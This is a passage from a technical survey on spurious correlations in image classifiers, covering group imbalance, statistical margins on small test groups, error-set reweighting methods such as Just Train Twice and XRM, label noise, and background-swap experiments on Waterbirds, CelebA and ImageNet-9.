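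Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 points. Adding only cats helped little or not at all, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both was less than 2 points better than adding only dogs. Training already gave extra weight to the dogs, so the gain from adding more probably came from their greater variety and not just from a more even balance.

They also proved that if only the classes are uneven, no training method can guarantee an excess error (the error above the best possible) smaller than

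1 / (600 × n_min^(1/3)),

however many majority images it has. To halve this bound, a developer needs eight times as many minority images. But for 56 images the bound is only 0.04 percentage points, so it can't explain a gap of 30 points.

A second theorem covers rare groups that are not rare classes. Its formula replaces the number of minority images, n_min, with n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj × τ, where n_maj is the number of majority images. The overlap τ runs from 0, if the two groups look nothing alike, to 1, if they look the same. With 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water, the expression equals 112 at no overlap and 1,113 at full overlap. The birds in these two groups overlap almost completely, but the backgrounds hardly overlap. How much the majority images help therefore depends on whether the network can separate the bird from the background.

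Even a group with many images may lack variety. Jo and colleagues trained Group DRO on a version of CelebA in which no blond men wore glasses, then tested it on blond men with glasses. Its worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the usual split. The network may have failed to generalise from a narrow sample, but the new split also created a new cue. Every man with glasses in the training set was now "not blond", so a network could learn that men with glasses are never blond.

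When the waterbirds shown on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test, Group DRO still scored 91.7% on Waterbirds, against 94.1% on the usual split with corrected species labels. The drop was probably small because the network could learn about seabirds from the ones on water.

Repeating the same few minority images adds no variety, so Luo and colleagues use an image generator to make new ones for rare clusters in the training set. They generate as many images as the set already contains, and also retrain the classifier's last layer on balanced generated images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA. But subsampling had already reached 89.1% and 85.6% by discarding more than 95% of the data. On these two benchmarks, the extra variety seems to add little beyond balancing.

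Adding minority images can also fail to help if their labels are poor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines large models trained on a weaker model's labels. When the weaker model had trained on balanced groups, a higher share of minority images in the large model's training data improved the result. When the weaker model had trained on the original, uneven mix, the benefit of training on its labels shrank as the minority share rose from its original level to 50%. This is probably because a weak model that relies on the background will label many waterbirds on land "landbird", so extra pictures of them teach the large model the wrong answer.

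### Varying the number and the correlation separately

An experiment would have to vary the number of minority images and the strength of the correlation independently to separate the two effects. Waterbirds suits this because a researcher can paste any bird onto any scene. The table shows how many waterbirds on water each combination needs. Landbirds follow the same counts with land and water swapped, so the classes stay equal in size. Blank cells mark combinations that would need more than the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set.

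| Waterbirds on land | 50% on matching background | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 44 | 209 | 1,089 |
| 55 | 55 | 220 | 1,045 | – |
| 220 | 220 | 880 | – | – |

Along a row, the correlation gets stronger while the number of minority images stays the same. The total number of images also grows, which should help a network that is only short of examples. If accuracy on waterbirds on land still falls, the network must be learning the cue. Down a column, the correlation stays the same and there are more images of every kind. If accuracy rises down the 50% column, where the background carries no information, a shortage of examples was limiting the network's accuracy.

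The experiments so far cover only parts of this grid. Idrissi and colleagues' two kinds of subsampling correspond almost exactly to two cells in the row for 55 images, 82.4% at a 95% match and 89.1% at a 50% match. Chatterji and colleagues varied the number of images without any cue. The experiment that raised the matched share of Waterbirds from 70% to 100% probably changed both the match and the number of images.

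When bird type and background match in 50% of images, waterbirds appear equally often on land and on water, so a shortage of waterbird images should lower accuracy on both backgrounds about equally. In Waterbirds, a shortage can therefore lower the worst group's score, but it can hardly produce a large gap between backgrounds without the spurious cue. In CelebA, a shortage alone could produce a large gap between men and women if men's hair looks different from women's.

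### The margin of error for a small group

Test scores have a large margin of error for small groups. The group counts for the two test sets add up to the totals Yang and colleagues give, and published scores fit a count of 180 blond men. For example, the 41.1% score from 2019 matches 74 out of 180 photographs.

If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the test has n images of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

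√(p × (1 − p) / n).

About 95% of measured accuracies will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, p. For 180 images and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 180), or 2.2 percentage points, so the margin is 4.4 points either way.

| Group | Images | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men, test | 180 | ± 4.4 points |
| CelebA, blond men, validation | 182 | ± 4.4 points |
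| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, test | 642 | ± 2.3 points |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, validation | 133 | ± 5.1 points |
| Waterbirds, landbirds on water, test | 2,255 | ± 1.2 points |

The margin of error is wider for accuracies near 50%. A score of 47.8% on the blond men has a margin of plus or minus 7.3 points. Near 100%, the interval becomes lopsided, and the Wilson interval is a better formula. For 160 correct out of 180, it gives a range from 83.5% to 92.7%.

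These margins describe how well a score predicts accuracy on new photographs from the same source. Comparing two models tested on the same 180 photographs requires another calculation, because an unusually easy or hard set affects both scores. Suppose one model gets 160 right and the other 150. If they disagree on 20 photographs, the first is right on 15 of those and the second on 5. Equally good models would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time. If they disagree on 40, the split is 25 to 15, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Papers in this field usually report only the two scores, so readers can't make this check.

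### Why the lowest of four scores is too low

Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of several measurements, and this pulls it downwards. Imagine a model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% on each of four groups, tested on 180 images from each. Some groups will come out a little above 90% by luck and others a little below, and the worst-group score picks the lowest. The minimum of four independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected worst-group accuracy is

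90 − 1.03 × 2.24 = 87.7%.

The model is equally accurate on all four groups, yet its scores would show a 2.3-point gap between the average and the worst group.

With the real group sizes, the downward bias in the minimum group accuracy is about 1 point on each benchmark, since most groups have far more than 180 images. The bias disappears if one group is truly much worse than the rest, because that group then comes out lowest every time. The minimum is therefore nearly unbiased for ordinary training but about a point too low for a method that has made the groups equal, which slightly understates the benefit of methods such as Group DRO.

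The downward bias in measured worst-group accuracy grows with the number of groups. NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, which makes 360 groups with an average of about 49 test images each. A model with a true accuracy of 90% on every group would have a lowest score of about 76%. Some of the groups seem to be much smaller than average. Yang and colleagues report worst-group scores of exactly 25.0% for one method and exactly 33.3% for two others, with no variation over three runs, as we would expect if the worst group had only a few images.

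*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports both worst-group accuracy and *minority-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group with the fewest training images. The training data determine which group is the minority group, so luck in the test can't affect the choice, as it can with worst-group accuracy. The two figures are often the same, since the minority group usually scores lowest.

### Differences between training runs and the choice of settings

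Training the same network twice on the same data gives different results, because the order of the images and the starting values of the last layer are random. Yang and colleagues report 69.1% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs. With so few runs, the 95% interval around that mean extends nearly 12 points in each direction. More runs would narrow the interval but would not make up for a small test set, because every run is tested on the same 180 blond men.

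Choosing a model's settings adds to the uncertainty. Most researchers pick the learning rate, the strength of the penalty on large parameters and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which for Waterbirds depends on as few as 133 images. If 50 combinations of settings all had a true accuracy of 90% on that group and their errors were independent, the best would score about 95% in validation by chance. Models tend to fail on the same images, so the real effect is smaller, but a difference of a few points in validation still doesn't reliably show which settings are better.

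Group labels in the validation set matter more than most differences between training methods. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy over four benchmarks fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues found that choosing by overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy 18.6 points below what the best possible choice achieved. Choosing by worst-*class* accuracy, which requires no group labels, reduced that gap to 5.0 points.

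The validation set is also a hidden source of minority images. In Waterbirds it has 599 images of birds on the wrong background, compared with 240 in the training set. Deep feature reweighting uses these images openly, by retraining the last layer on a balanced part of the validation set. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, it reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. A version that retrained the last layer on training images reached only 90.2% and 80.7%, according to Jo and colleagues. The validation set gave the better result on CelebA even though it has only 182 images of blond men, compared with 1,387 in the training set. This may be because a network that has memorised its training images represents them differently from new ones, which makes them less suitable for retraining the last layer.

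### Which gaps survive, and which rankings don't

The large gaps reported in 2019 are far too big to be due to chance in the test sample. The worst-group scores of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA have margins of error of only 3.8 and 7.2 points.

But the size of the Waterbirds gap depends heavily on training settings. Even excluding runs that strongly penalize large parameters, published worst-group scores for ordinary training range from 60.0% to 85.5%. The top score is only 3.6 points below the best result in the same study, or about 23 of the 642 photographs. That difference is larger than the variation between runs, so balancing the groups probably helps, but most of the original gap disappears with better training settings.

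The CelebA gap holds up better. Even with 50 combinations of settings to choose from, ordinary training reached only 79.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 85.6% for subsampling the groups and 86.9% for Group DRO. Those differences amount to 11 and 13 photographs of blond men. The average accuracy of ordinary training is usually about 95%, so a gap of around 15 points remains between the average and the worst group.

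Most rankings of methods are not confirmed when the methods are retested. Idrissi and colleagues tested whether the differences between methods were larger than the variation between runs. On the two image benchmarks, they found no significant differences among methods that use group labels in training, or among those that don't. Liu and colleagues had reported that Just Train Twice improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training on four benchmarks. When Idrissi and colleagues compared the two on the same benchmarks, the average gain was 0.6 points, and on CelebA Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training.

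Scores in recent comparisons are even closer. In Jo and colleagues' table, seven methods score between 88.8% and 91.0% on CelebA's worst group. If that group was the blond men, the gap between the best and worst of these methods is four photographs. On Waterbirds, six methods score between 89.0% and 90.8%, a gap of about 12 photographs. More photographs than that have the wrong species label in the Waterbirds test set.

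The ranking of methods also changes from one benchmark to another. Bell and colleagues compared the worst-group scores that Yang and colleagues had published for the same methods on different benchmarks. Methods that scored well on Waterbirds were only somewhat more likely to score well on CelebA, and they tended to score poorly on NICO++. Deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, though the tiny groups in NICO++ may partly explain this. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods using the same methodology, LISA did best on Waterbirds instead.

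## Why searching for high-loss images confuses label errors with minority groups

Group DRO and group subsampling need a group label for each training image, which few datasets have. Just Train Twice and several similar methods try to find the minority images without these labels. They train a preliminary model, then train again with extra weight on the images where the model's prediction differed from the label. This works if the prediction differed because a spurious cue contradicts the label. But predictions also tend to differ from labels that are incorrect, and the second round then gives extra weight to those false labels.

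### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues train two networks in four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after T passes through the data.
2. Run every training image through this network and collect the ones it misclassifies. This collection is the *error set*.
3. Build a new training set in which each image from the error set appears λ times and every other image appears once.
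4. Train a new network on this set in the ordinary way.

Just Train Twice trained its first network for T = 60 epochs on Waterbirds and upweighted the images it misclassified by λ = 100. On CelebA it used T = 1 and λ = 50. These values were chosen by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so the method still needs group labels there. On Waterbirds, accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 and dropped at much smaller or larger values. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the training images and there are no misclassified images left to upweight.

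The method therefore assumes that at some point in training the network has learned the cue but not yet the exceptions to it. It also assumes that every label is correct, so it treats every mistake as a sign that the image is hard for the network.

### XRM

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that a method for finding groups shouldn't need group labels to decide when to stop. Their own method, XRM (cross-risk minimisation), uses none:

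1. Create two identical networks and assign each training image at random to one of them. Each network trains only on its own half.
2. At every training step, compute each image's prediction from the network that does not train on it.
3. If this prediction differs from the label, replace the label with the prediction, with probability (p − 1/c) × c/(c − 1). Here p is the probability the network gives to its answer and c is the number of classes.
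4. After training, compare both networks' answers with the original labels. Images that either network misclassifies form a "mistake" set, and the others form a "no mistake" set.
5. Treat each combination of class and set as a group, and train a new network with Group DRO.

With two classes, the probability in step 3 is 2p − 1. For example, if a picture shows a gull in a forest and the network that never trained on that picture gives "landbird" a probability of 90%, XRM changes the label to "landbird" with probability 80%. XRM changes labels to make both networks rely more on the cue, because an ordinary network gets many minority images right and the search would miss them. For the same reason, Pezeshki and colleagues pick the settings that produce the most changed labels.

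Group DRO worked about as well with XRM's groups as with the recorded ones. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 88.1% with XRM's groups and 86.5% with the recorded groups. On CelebA, the scores were 89.1% and 88.3%.

XRM assumes that whatever a network learns fastest is spurious. Pezeshki and colleagues show that XRM can lower accuracy when this is false, using two datasets of coloured digits whose training data are indistinguishable. In the first, shape is the reliable feature and colour is the spurious cue, and XRM raised test accuracy from 37% to 71%. In the second, colour is the reliable feature, and XRM lowered test accuracy from 85% to 57%.

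### One mistake, two explanations

Pezeshki and colleagues note that CrossSplit, a 2023 method for training on data with wrong labels, is similar to XRM. Both train two networks on separate halves of the data and look for confident mistakes on held-out images. CrossSplit treats such a mistake as a sign that the label is wrong, whereas XRM treats it as a sign that the image belongs to a minority group.

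Suppose two Waterbirds pictures with forest backgrounds are both labelled "waterbird", but one shows a gull and the other shows a mislabelled sparrow. A network that relies on the background predicts "landbird" for both, so its loss is high on both.

A small rate of label error can produce as many mislabelled images as there are minority images. Flipping 5% of the 4,795 training labels at random gives about 240 wrong labels, and the training set has 240 minority images (184 + 56). About 175 of the wrong labels would be on landbirds on land and 53 on waterbirds on water. The other 12 would be on minority images, whose new labels would match their backgrounds.

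A network that classified images only by background would misclassify every image whose background contradicts its label. The next table shows what these errors would include.

| Labels flipped | Wrong labels in the error set | Correctly labelled minority images | Share of error set with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 240 | 0% |
| 1% | 46 | 238 | 16% |
| 5% | 228 | 228 | 50% |
| 10% | 456 | 216 | 68% |
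| 20% | 911 | 192 | 83% |
| 30% | 1,367 | 168 | 89% |

A better first network would not solve the problem. A network that recognised every bird and ignored the background would classify both the gull and the mislabelled sparrow correctly, so its error set would contain only mislabelled images.

The extra weight in the second round causes most of the damage. With 5% of labels flipped, 3,323 landbirds on land keep the right label and count once each. The 175 labelled "waterbird" count 100 times each, or 17,500 in total, so 84% of the weight on landbirds on land is on images with the wrong label. Unless the new network memorises the mislabelled images individually, it reduces its loss most by classifying landbirds on land as waterbirds. If each upweighted image counts λ times, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones once the flip rate passes 1/(1 + λ), which is about 1% for the λ of 100 used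 on Waterbirds and 2% for the 50 used on CelebA.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Three groups of researchers have flipped labels at random and measured the effect on worst-group accuracy.

Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, flipped up to 30% of the training labels and trained ResNet-50s with several methods. Their own method, END, gives extra weight to images that a first model is uncertain about, whether or not it misclassifies them.

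In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues studied methods that retrain only a network's last layer. They started from networks trained on clean labels and retrained the last layer on half of the validation set, after flipping some of its labels. One method, SELF, retrains on the mistakes with the highest loss. Another, RAD, gives extra weight to the mistakes of a deliberately crude classifier. They also tested label spreading, a repair made before the search for mistakes. It replaces each image's label with the most common label among the images that the network represents most similarly.

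In their 2026 paper on optimal transport, Jo and colleagues flipped labels in the full training set, so that the errors affected the whole network and not just its last layer. Their method gives more weight to a training image if its features are close to those of minority-group validation images with the same label, and it doesn't look for mistakes.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent at each flip rate.

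| Method | Tested by | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Oh and colleagues | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 48.7 | 48.5 |
| Just Train Twice | Oh and colleagues | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 15.1 |
| END | Oh and colleagues | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| SELF | Stromberg and colleagues | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 83.5 | 60.7 |
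| RAD | Stromberg and colleagues | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 | 83.9 | 0.0 |
| RAD with label spreading | Stromberg and colleagues | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 83.9 | 79.5 |
| RAD with label spreading | Jo and colleagues | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | Jo and colleagues | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 54.8 |
| Optimal-transport weights | Jo and colleagues | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 78.2 |

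Ordinary training loses little, and a short derivation explains why. If an image shows a waterbird with probability p and somebody flips a share η of all labels, the probability that its label says "waterbird" becomes

(1 − η) × p + η × (1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η) × p.

For any η below one half, this is above 50% exactly when p is. Random flips make every answer less certain but don't change which answer is more probable. So random errors in the training labels poorly explain the low worst-group scores of ordinary training. They become harmful when a method searches for high-loss images.

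Just Train Twice fails in the way the weight calculation predicts. With 30% of labels flipped, its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 10.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing all its answers would give 89.3%, the same accuracy as ordinary training at that flip rate. The network had learned to tell the two classes apart but had swapped their labels. The collapse came at a higher flip rate than the 1% in the calculation, perhaps because a real network memorises some of the mislabelled images. On CelebA with 20% of labels flipped, average accuracy was 24.5% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have collapsed and others not.

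SELF is even more fragile because it keeps only the mistakes with the highest loss. Half of the Waterbirds validation set is about 600 images, so some 60 wrong labels were enough to take SELF from 92.8% to 7.6%. Stromberg and colleagues explain that a training loss that resists wrong labels doesn't help here, because the network still classifies a mislabelled image correctly. Its prediction then doesn't match the wrong label, so the image counts as a mistake and goes into the error set.

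Label spreading repairs most of the damage if the network has learned from clean labels, because images of the same class then lie close together. When Jo and colleagues trained the whole network with 30% of labels flipped, RAD with label spreading scored 68.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.9% in the original test.

Group DRO does poorly even though it has group labels and never collects an error set. Wrong labels keep a group's loss high, which keeps its weight high. If the groups are based on the recorded labels, flipping 10% of those labels leaves about 50 real waterbirds in the group "waterbird, land background" and adds about 350 landbirds. Group DRO would then give a large weight to a group in which 87% of the labels are wrong.

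Errors confined to the minority groups do far more harm per label. Jo and colleagues flipped between 10% and 60% of the labels in only the Waterbirds minority groups, and RAD with label spreading fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. Even at 60%, only about 144 labels are wrong, or 3% of the training set. The neighbours of a gull in a forest probably include many landbirds in forests, so a vote among them can confirm the wrong label. Jo and colleagues' method still scored 78.3% with 60% flipped, but it relies on correct class and group labels in the validation set.

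### Real errors don't always contradict the cue

In all of these experiments, the researchers flipped labels after the images were made, so a landbird on land relabelled "waterbird" contradicts its background. The species errors in Waterbirds arose before Sagawa and colleagues matched most backgrounds to the labels, so most of the mislabelled meadowlarks and towhees are on water. A network that relies on the background predicts their labels, which keeps them out of its error set. This may be why Just Train Twice does well on the original Waterbirds despite its sensitivity to flipped labels.

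The coloured digits that XRM handled well have the same property. The label doesn't match the digit's shape in a quarter of the images, but the colour follows the recorded label. Networks that rely on colour therefore misclassify mislabelled digits no more often than others. XRM came within 4 points of the 75% that a classifier using only the shape would score.

CelebA's errors are more like the planted ones, since the annotators labelled existing photographs. If they marked a dark-haired man as blond, both his hair and his gender are evidence against the label. At most an eighth of the blond men in the test set can be plain errors of this sort. If the same limit holds in training, Just Train Twice would give 50-fold weight to up to about 170 non-blond men labelled "blond". They would then count as up to about 8,500 images, against the 66,874 non-blond men with the right label. This is too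 little to reverse the network's answer for dark-haired men, but it pushes the network towards calling them blond.

### Wrong group labels

A sparrow labeled as a waterbird has the wrong class label. If a gull in a forest is labeled as being on water, its attribute label is wrong, which puts it in the wrong group even though it is still correctly labeled as a waterbird. This error causes a different kind of harm from a wrong class label.

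*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced RAD, analyses how wrong attribute labels affect a linear classifier when the two classes are equally common and every group has the same spread. In this setting, it proves that group reweighting and group subsampling get steadily worse as more attribute labels are wrong, but never do worse than ordinary training. They match ordinary training when half of the attribute labels are wrong, because the labels then carry no information.

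The decline is steep at first. Let q be the true share of each minority group in the data and p the share of attribute labels that are wrong. The share of images recorded as belonging to that group is

q′ = (1 − p) × q + p × (1/2 − q).

If q is 2.5%, as in a balanced dataset with 95% matching backgrounds, and p is 5%, then q′ is 4.75%, and half of the images in each recorded minority group really belong to the majority. Subsampling the recorded groups to equal size gives each true minority group a share of

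(1 − p) × q / (4q′) + p × q / (4 × (1/2 − q′)) = 12.6%,

when it should be 25%. The background would still match the bird in 75% of the images, although the groups look balanced. With 10% of attribute labels wrong, it would match in 84%.

On CelebA, methods that use attribute labels performed worse as Stromberg and colleagues flipped more of those labels. RAD, which uses no attribute labels, outperformed these methods once 10% of the labels were wrong. Flipping labels had little effect on Waterbirds, but that result is weak evidence about the benchmark's training set, because the team retrained on part of the validation set, where half of each class is on each background.

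Wrong attribute labels don't affect RAD because it doesn't use them. But it forms its groups from a classifier's mistakes, and it scored 0% on CelebA when 20% of the class labels were wrong.

### Pruning rare images by mistake

Methods for cleaning up noisy data make the opposite error and treat minority images as mislabeled. According to Oh and colleagues, many of these methods assume that images with a low loss probably have correct labels. Co-teaching, for example, trains two networks, each of which selects low-loss images for the other to train on. On Waterbirds, this selection would tend to drop correctly labeled gulls in forests.

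*Confident learning*, a widely used way of finding label errors, shows how the mistake happens. For each image, it uses a classifier trained without that image to estimate the probability that the image shows, say, a waterbird. It then averages these probabilities over all images labeled "landbird". If an image labeled "waterbird" has a probability below that average, confident learning treats the label as an error and removes the image. The same rule applies to images labeled "landbird", with the two classes swapped.

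Suppose the classifier gives landbirds on land an average waterbird probability of 2%, and landbirds on water 40%. The average over all landbirds in the training set is then 3.9%. Suppose also that a blurred gull in a forest looks twice as likely to be a waterbird as a landbird, judging by the bird alone. Landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by about 62 to 1 in the training set, so the gull's odds of being a waterbird are 2 to 62, a probability of about 3%. Because this is below the landbird average of 3.9%, confident learning would discard the picture, even though its label is right and the bird's appearance favours that label.

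Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, train a separate classifier and compute separate thresholds for each value of the attribute. In Waterbirds, one classifier would be trained only on images with land backgrounds, and 56 of those 3,554 images show waterbirds. If its probabilities match the true frequencies, the threshold, which is the average waterbird probability for landbirds on land, can't be much above 1.6%. The blurred gull's probability is still 3%, but that is now above the threshold, so the picture stays in the training set.

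Li and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 artificial data points, 70% of them in the larger of two populations. They mislabelled 40% of the positive examples in the smaller population, 20% of the negative examples in the larger one, and 5% of the rest. Their method found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did, and a larger share of the labels it removed were wrong. The advantage was largest in the smaller population. The test favours using a separate model for each population, because they used a linear classifier and built the data so that no single straight line could separate the classes in both. A deep network might be able to learn both patterns at once. The method also did better than ordinary confident learning on hate-speech data, where annotators mislabel posts about some groups more often than posts about others.

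Separate classifiers also have limits. One trained only on the land backgrounds in Waterbirds would have just 56 waterbirds to learn from. And if CelebA's annotators consistently required lighter hair for men than for women before labeling them blond, a classifier trained only on men would learn that rule and not flag the labels as errors.

The argument that noise-resistant training hurts minority groups is stronger than the evidence for it. Oh and colleagues also tried ordinary training with a loss function that gives high-loss images less influence. On the unmodified labels, it scored 67.4% on the worst Waterbirds group, against 68.7% for the usual loss, and 50.2% on the worst CelebA group, against 48.7%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Deleting high-loss images could do more harm than reducing their influence.

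### What real error sets contain

Even without planted label errors, the error sets that Liu and colleagues collected on the original benchmarks include images that the model misclassified for reasons other than the cue.

Liu and colleagues report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training set. These figures imply that the Waterbirds error set had about 260 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 4 landbirds on land and 137 waterbirds on water. More than half of the images had a background that matched the label, so relying on the background can't explain these errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network made them because waterbirds are scarce. Some of the 137 could also be landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds, since the waterbirds-on-water group contains about 68 of these.

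In CelebA, about three-quarters of the error set were blond women. Relying on gender makes a classifier more likely to call a woman blond, so that reliance should have helped with these images. END selects images by uncertainty, but on Waterbirds with 30% of labels flipped, minority images still made up at most 30% of the set it selected.

The success of Just Train Twice doesn't show that it finds the images the network misclassified because of the cue. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they instead removed the waterbirds on water, it fell to 80.7%.

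## Experiments that isolate reliance on the cue

Researchers can separate the effect of the background from other causes of error by changing the background while keeping the same bird and label. If the model's answer changes, the background must be responsible.

### The same bird on land and on water

In a paired swap, a researcher pastes each test bird onto a land scene and a water scene, at the same size and in the same place, and runs the model on both pictures. For n birds,

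flip rate = (1/n) × Σ [answer for bird i on land ≠ answer for bird i on water],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree.

The formula for the flip rate doesn't include the label, so errors in the test labels can't affect the rate. Image difficulty can still affect it, because predictions flip more easily for blurred birds than for sharp ones.

The flip rate also limits how large the gap between groups can be. Suppose the model classifies a share u of the waterbirds correctly only on water, and a share v correctly only on land. The flip rate is u + v, and the accuracy gap between the two backgrounds is u − v. In the run by Sagawa and colleagues that scored 60.0%, the gap was about 30 points, so at least about 30% of the waterbirds would have flipped if the birds in the two groups were equally hard to classify. A model can also have a high flip rate and no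 gap. If u and v are both 10%, the two groups score the same, although 20% of the answers depend on the background.

Some answers might change whenever the scenery changes, even from one lake to another. A careful test therefore also swaps scenes of the same type and subtracts:

excess flip rate = flip rate (land against water) − flip rate (two scenes of the same type).

The standard test set doesn't allow this comparison because each bird appears only once. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) divides it into an "Original" half with matching backgrounds and a "Flip" half with mismatched ones, 2,897 images each. Despite the name "Flip", the two halves show different birds, so comparing them gives the ordinary gap between groups. Holding the bird type fixed also matters when searching for the pattern of network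 activity that represents "land". In *SwordBench* (2026), random samples gave patterns that reflected the type of bird, so the search compared landbirds on land with landbirds on water.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, built matched pairs for Waterbirds by keeping the bird and changing the background. They measured how far the network's score for its original answer fell and kept only the pairs in which it fell by more than a threshold. Their percentages therefore describe only pictures in which the background matters and can't be read as flip rates.

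To find where in the network the background has its effect, they took these pairs and, at each layer, replaced the part of one picture's representation that corresponds to the background with the same part from the other picture. In early layers, this swap reproduced most of the change in score. In 90.8% of pairs, it stopped doing so beyond some depth in a ResNet-50, typically about 60% of the way through. By then, the background's influence had probably spread to other positions, including the bird's. This weakens the evidence from heat maps, because a map computed from a late layer could highlight the bird even if the network was using the water.

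Wang and Lu also removed the background from the test pictures. Worst-group accuracy for ordinary training rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, and accuracy on pictures with a matching background fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. We would expect both changes if the model uses the background on both kinds of picture. Both accuracies are averages over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

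### Objects and backgrounds from ImageNet

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran a wider range of tests on ImageNet-9, a selection of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. They cut out the objects and placed them on other backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unedited photographs. The figure for black backgrounds comes from Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues.

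| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9% |
| Object on black | 85.6% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Background only, with scenery tiled over the object | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 11.1%, so the network can infer a good deal about the class from the background alone. But that doesn't show that it uses the background when the object is visible. The 14.3-point difference between the second and fourth rows is better evidence, because both sets contain cut-out objects and differ only in whether the background fits the class.

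The second row controls for pasting artefacts. Cutting out an object leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene, which can confuse a network that has never seen them. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points even when the new background came from the right class. Without this control, nearly a third of the 20.7-point drop would be wrongly attributed to reliance on the background.

Background-only images have a different flaw. The hole left by the object shows how large it was, which is a clue to its class because insects and vehicles fill different shares of the picture. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects against black, so it couldn't have learned anything about scenery, but it still scored about 23% on background-only images.

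They also tested whether a shortage of training images could explain the gap by training networks on datasets from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9. Accuracy rose with more data on every test set, but the gap between fitting and random backgrounds hardly changed. Training on objects with random backgrounds did shrink the gap. It raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original photographs.

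The gap is an average, and backgrounds chosen to mislead the network reduce accuracy far more. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class.

### Birds on grey

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran a similar test on Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, which introduced deep feature reweighting. They trained ResNet-50s in the ordinary way on versions of the dataset with different shares of matching backgrounds, and on birds against plain grey. They then tested each network on birds against scenery and against grey.

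| Training images | Worst group, scenery | Worst group, grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on matching background | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on the usual 95% mix misclassified 26.2% of its worst group when the background was scenery, but only 6.3% when it was grey. Wrong labels and unrecognisable birds would cause errors on grey backgrounds too, so they can't explain most of the failures on scenery. If this version of the dataset has the species errors described earlier, about 7% of the birds labelled "waterbird" are landbirds, which could account for most of the errors on grey.

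Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background correctly classified 94% of the birds on a grey background. It had learned what the birds look like but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Adding scores corresponds to multiplying odds, so this supports the odds calculation used earlier.

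The drop between grey and scenery is not a pure measure of the cue. In the last row of the table, the network trained on grey also lost 20 points when tested on scenery, even though its training pictures could not have taught it the link between water and waterbirds. Unfamiliar clutter may have caused the loss, or the network may have learned the link during pretraining on ImageNet.

The network trained on an even mix is a better baseline because its training images included scenery, but the scenery didn't predict the label. It lost only 2.8 points between grey backgrounds and scenery, while the network trained on the 95% mix lost 19.9, so about 17 points are probably due to the cue. The even mix also contains more birds on the "wrong" background, so a little of the 17 could come from those extra examples.

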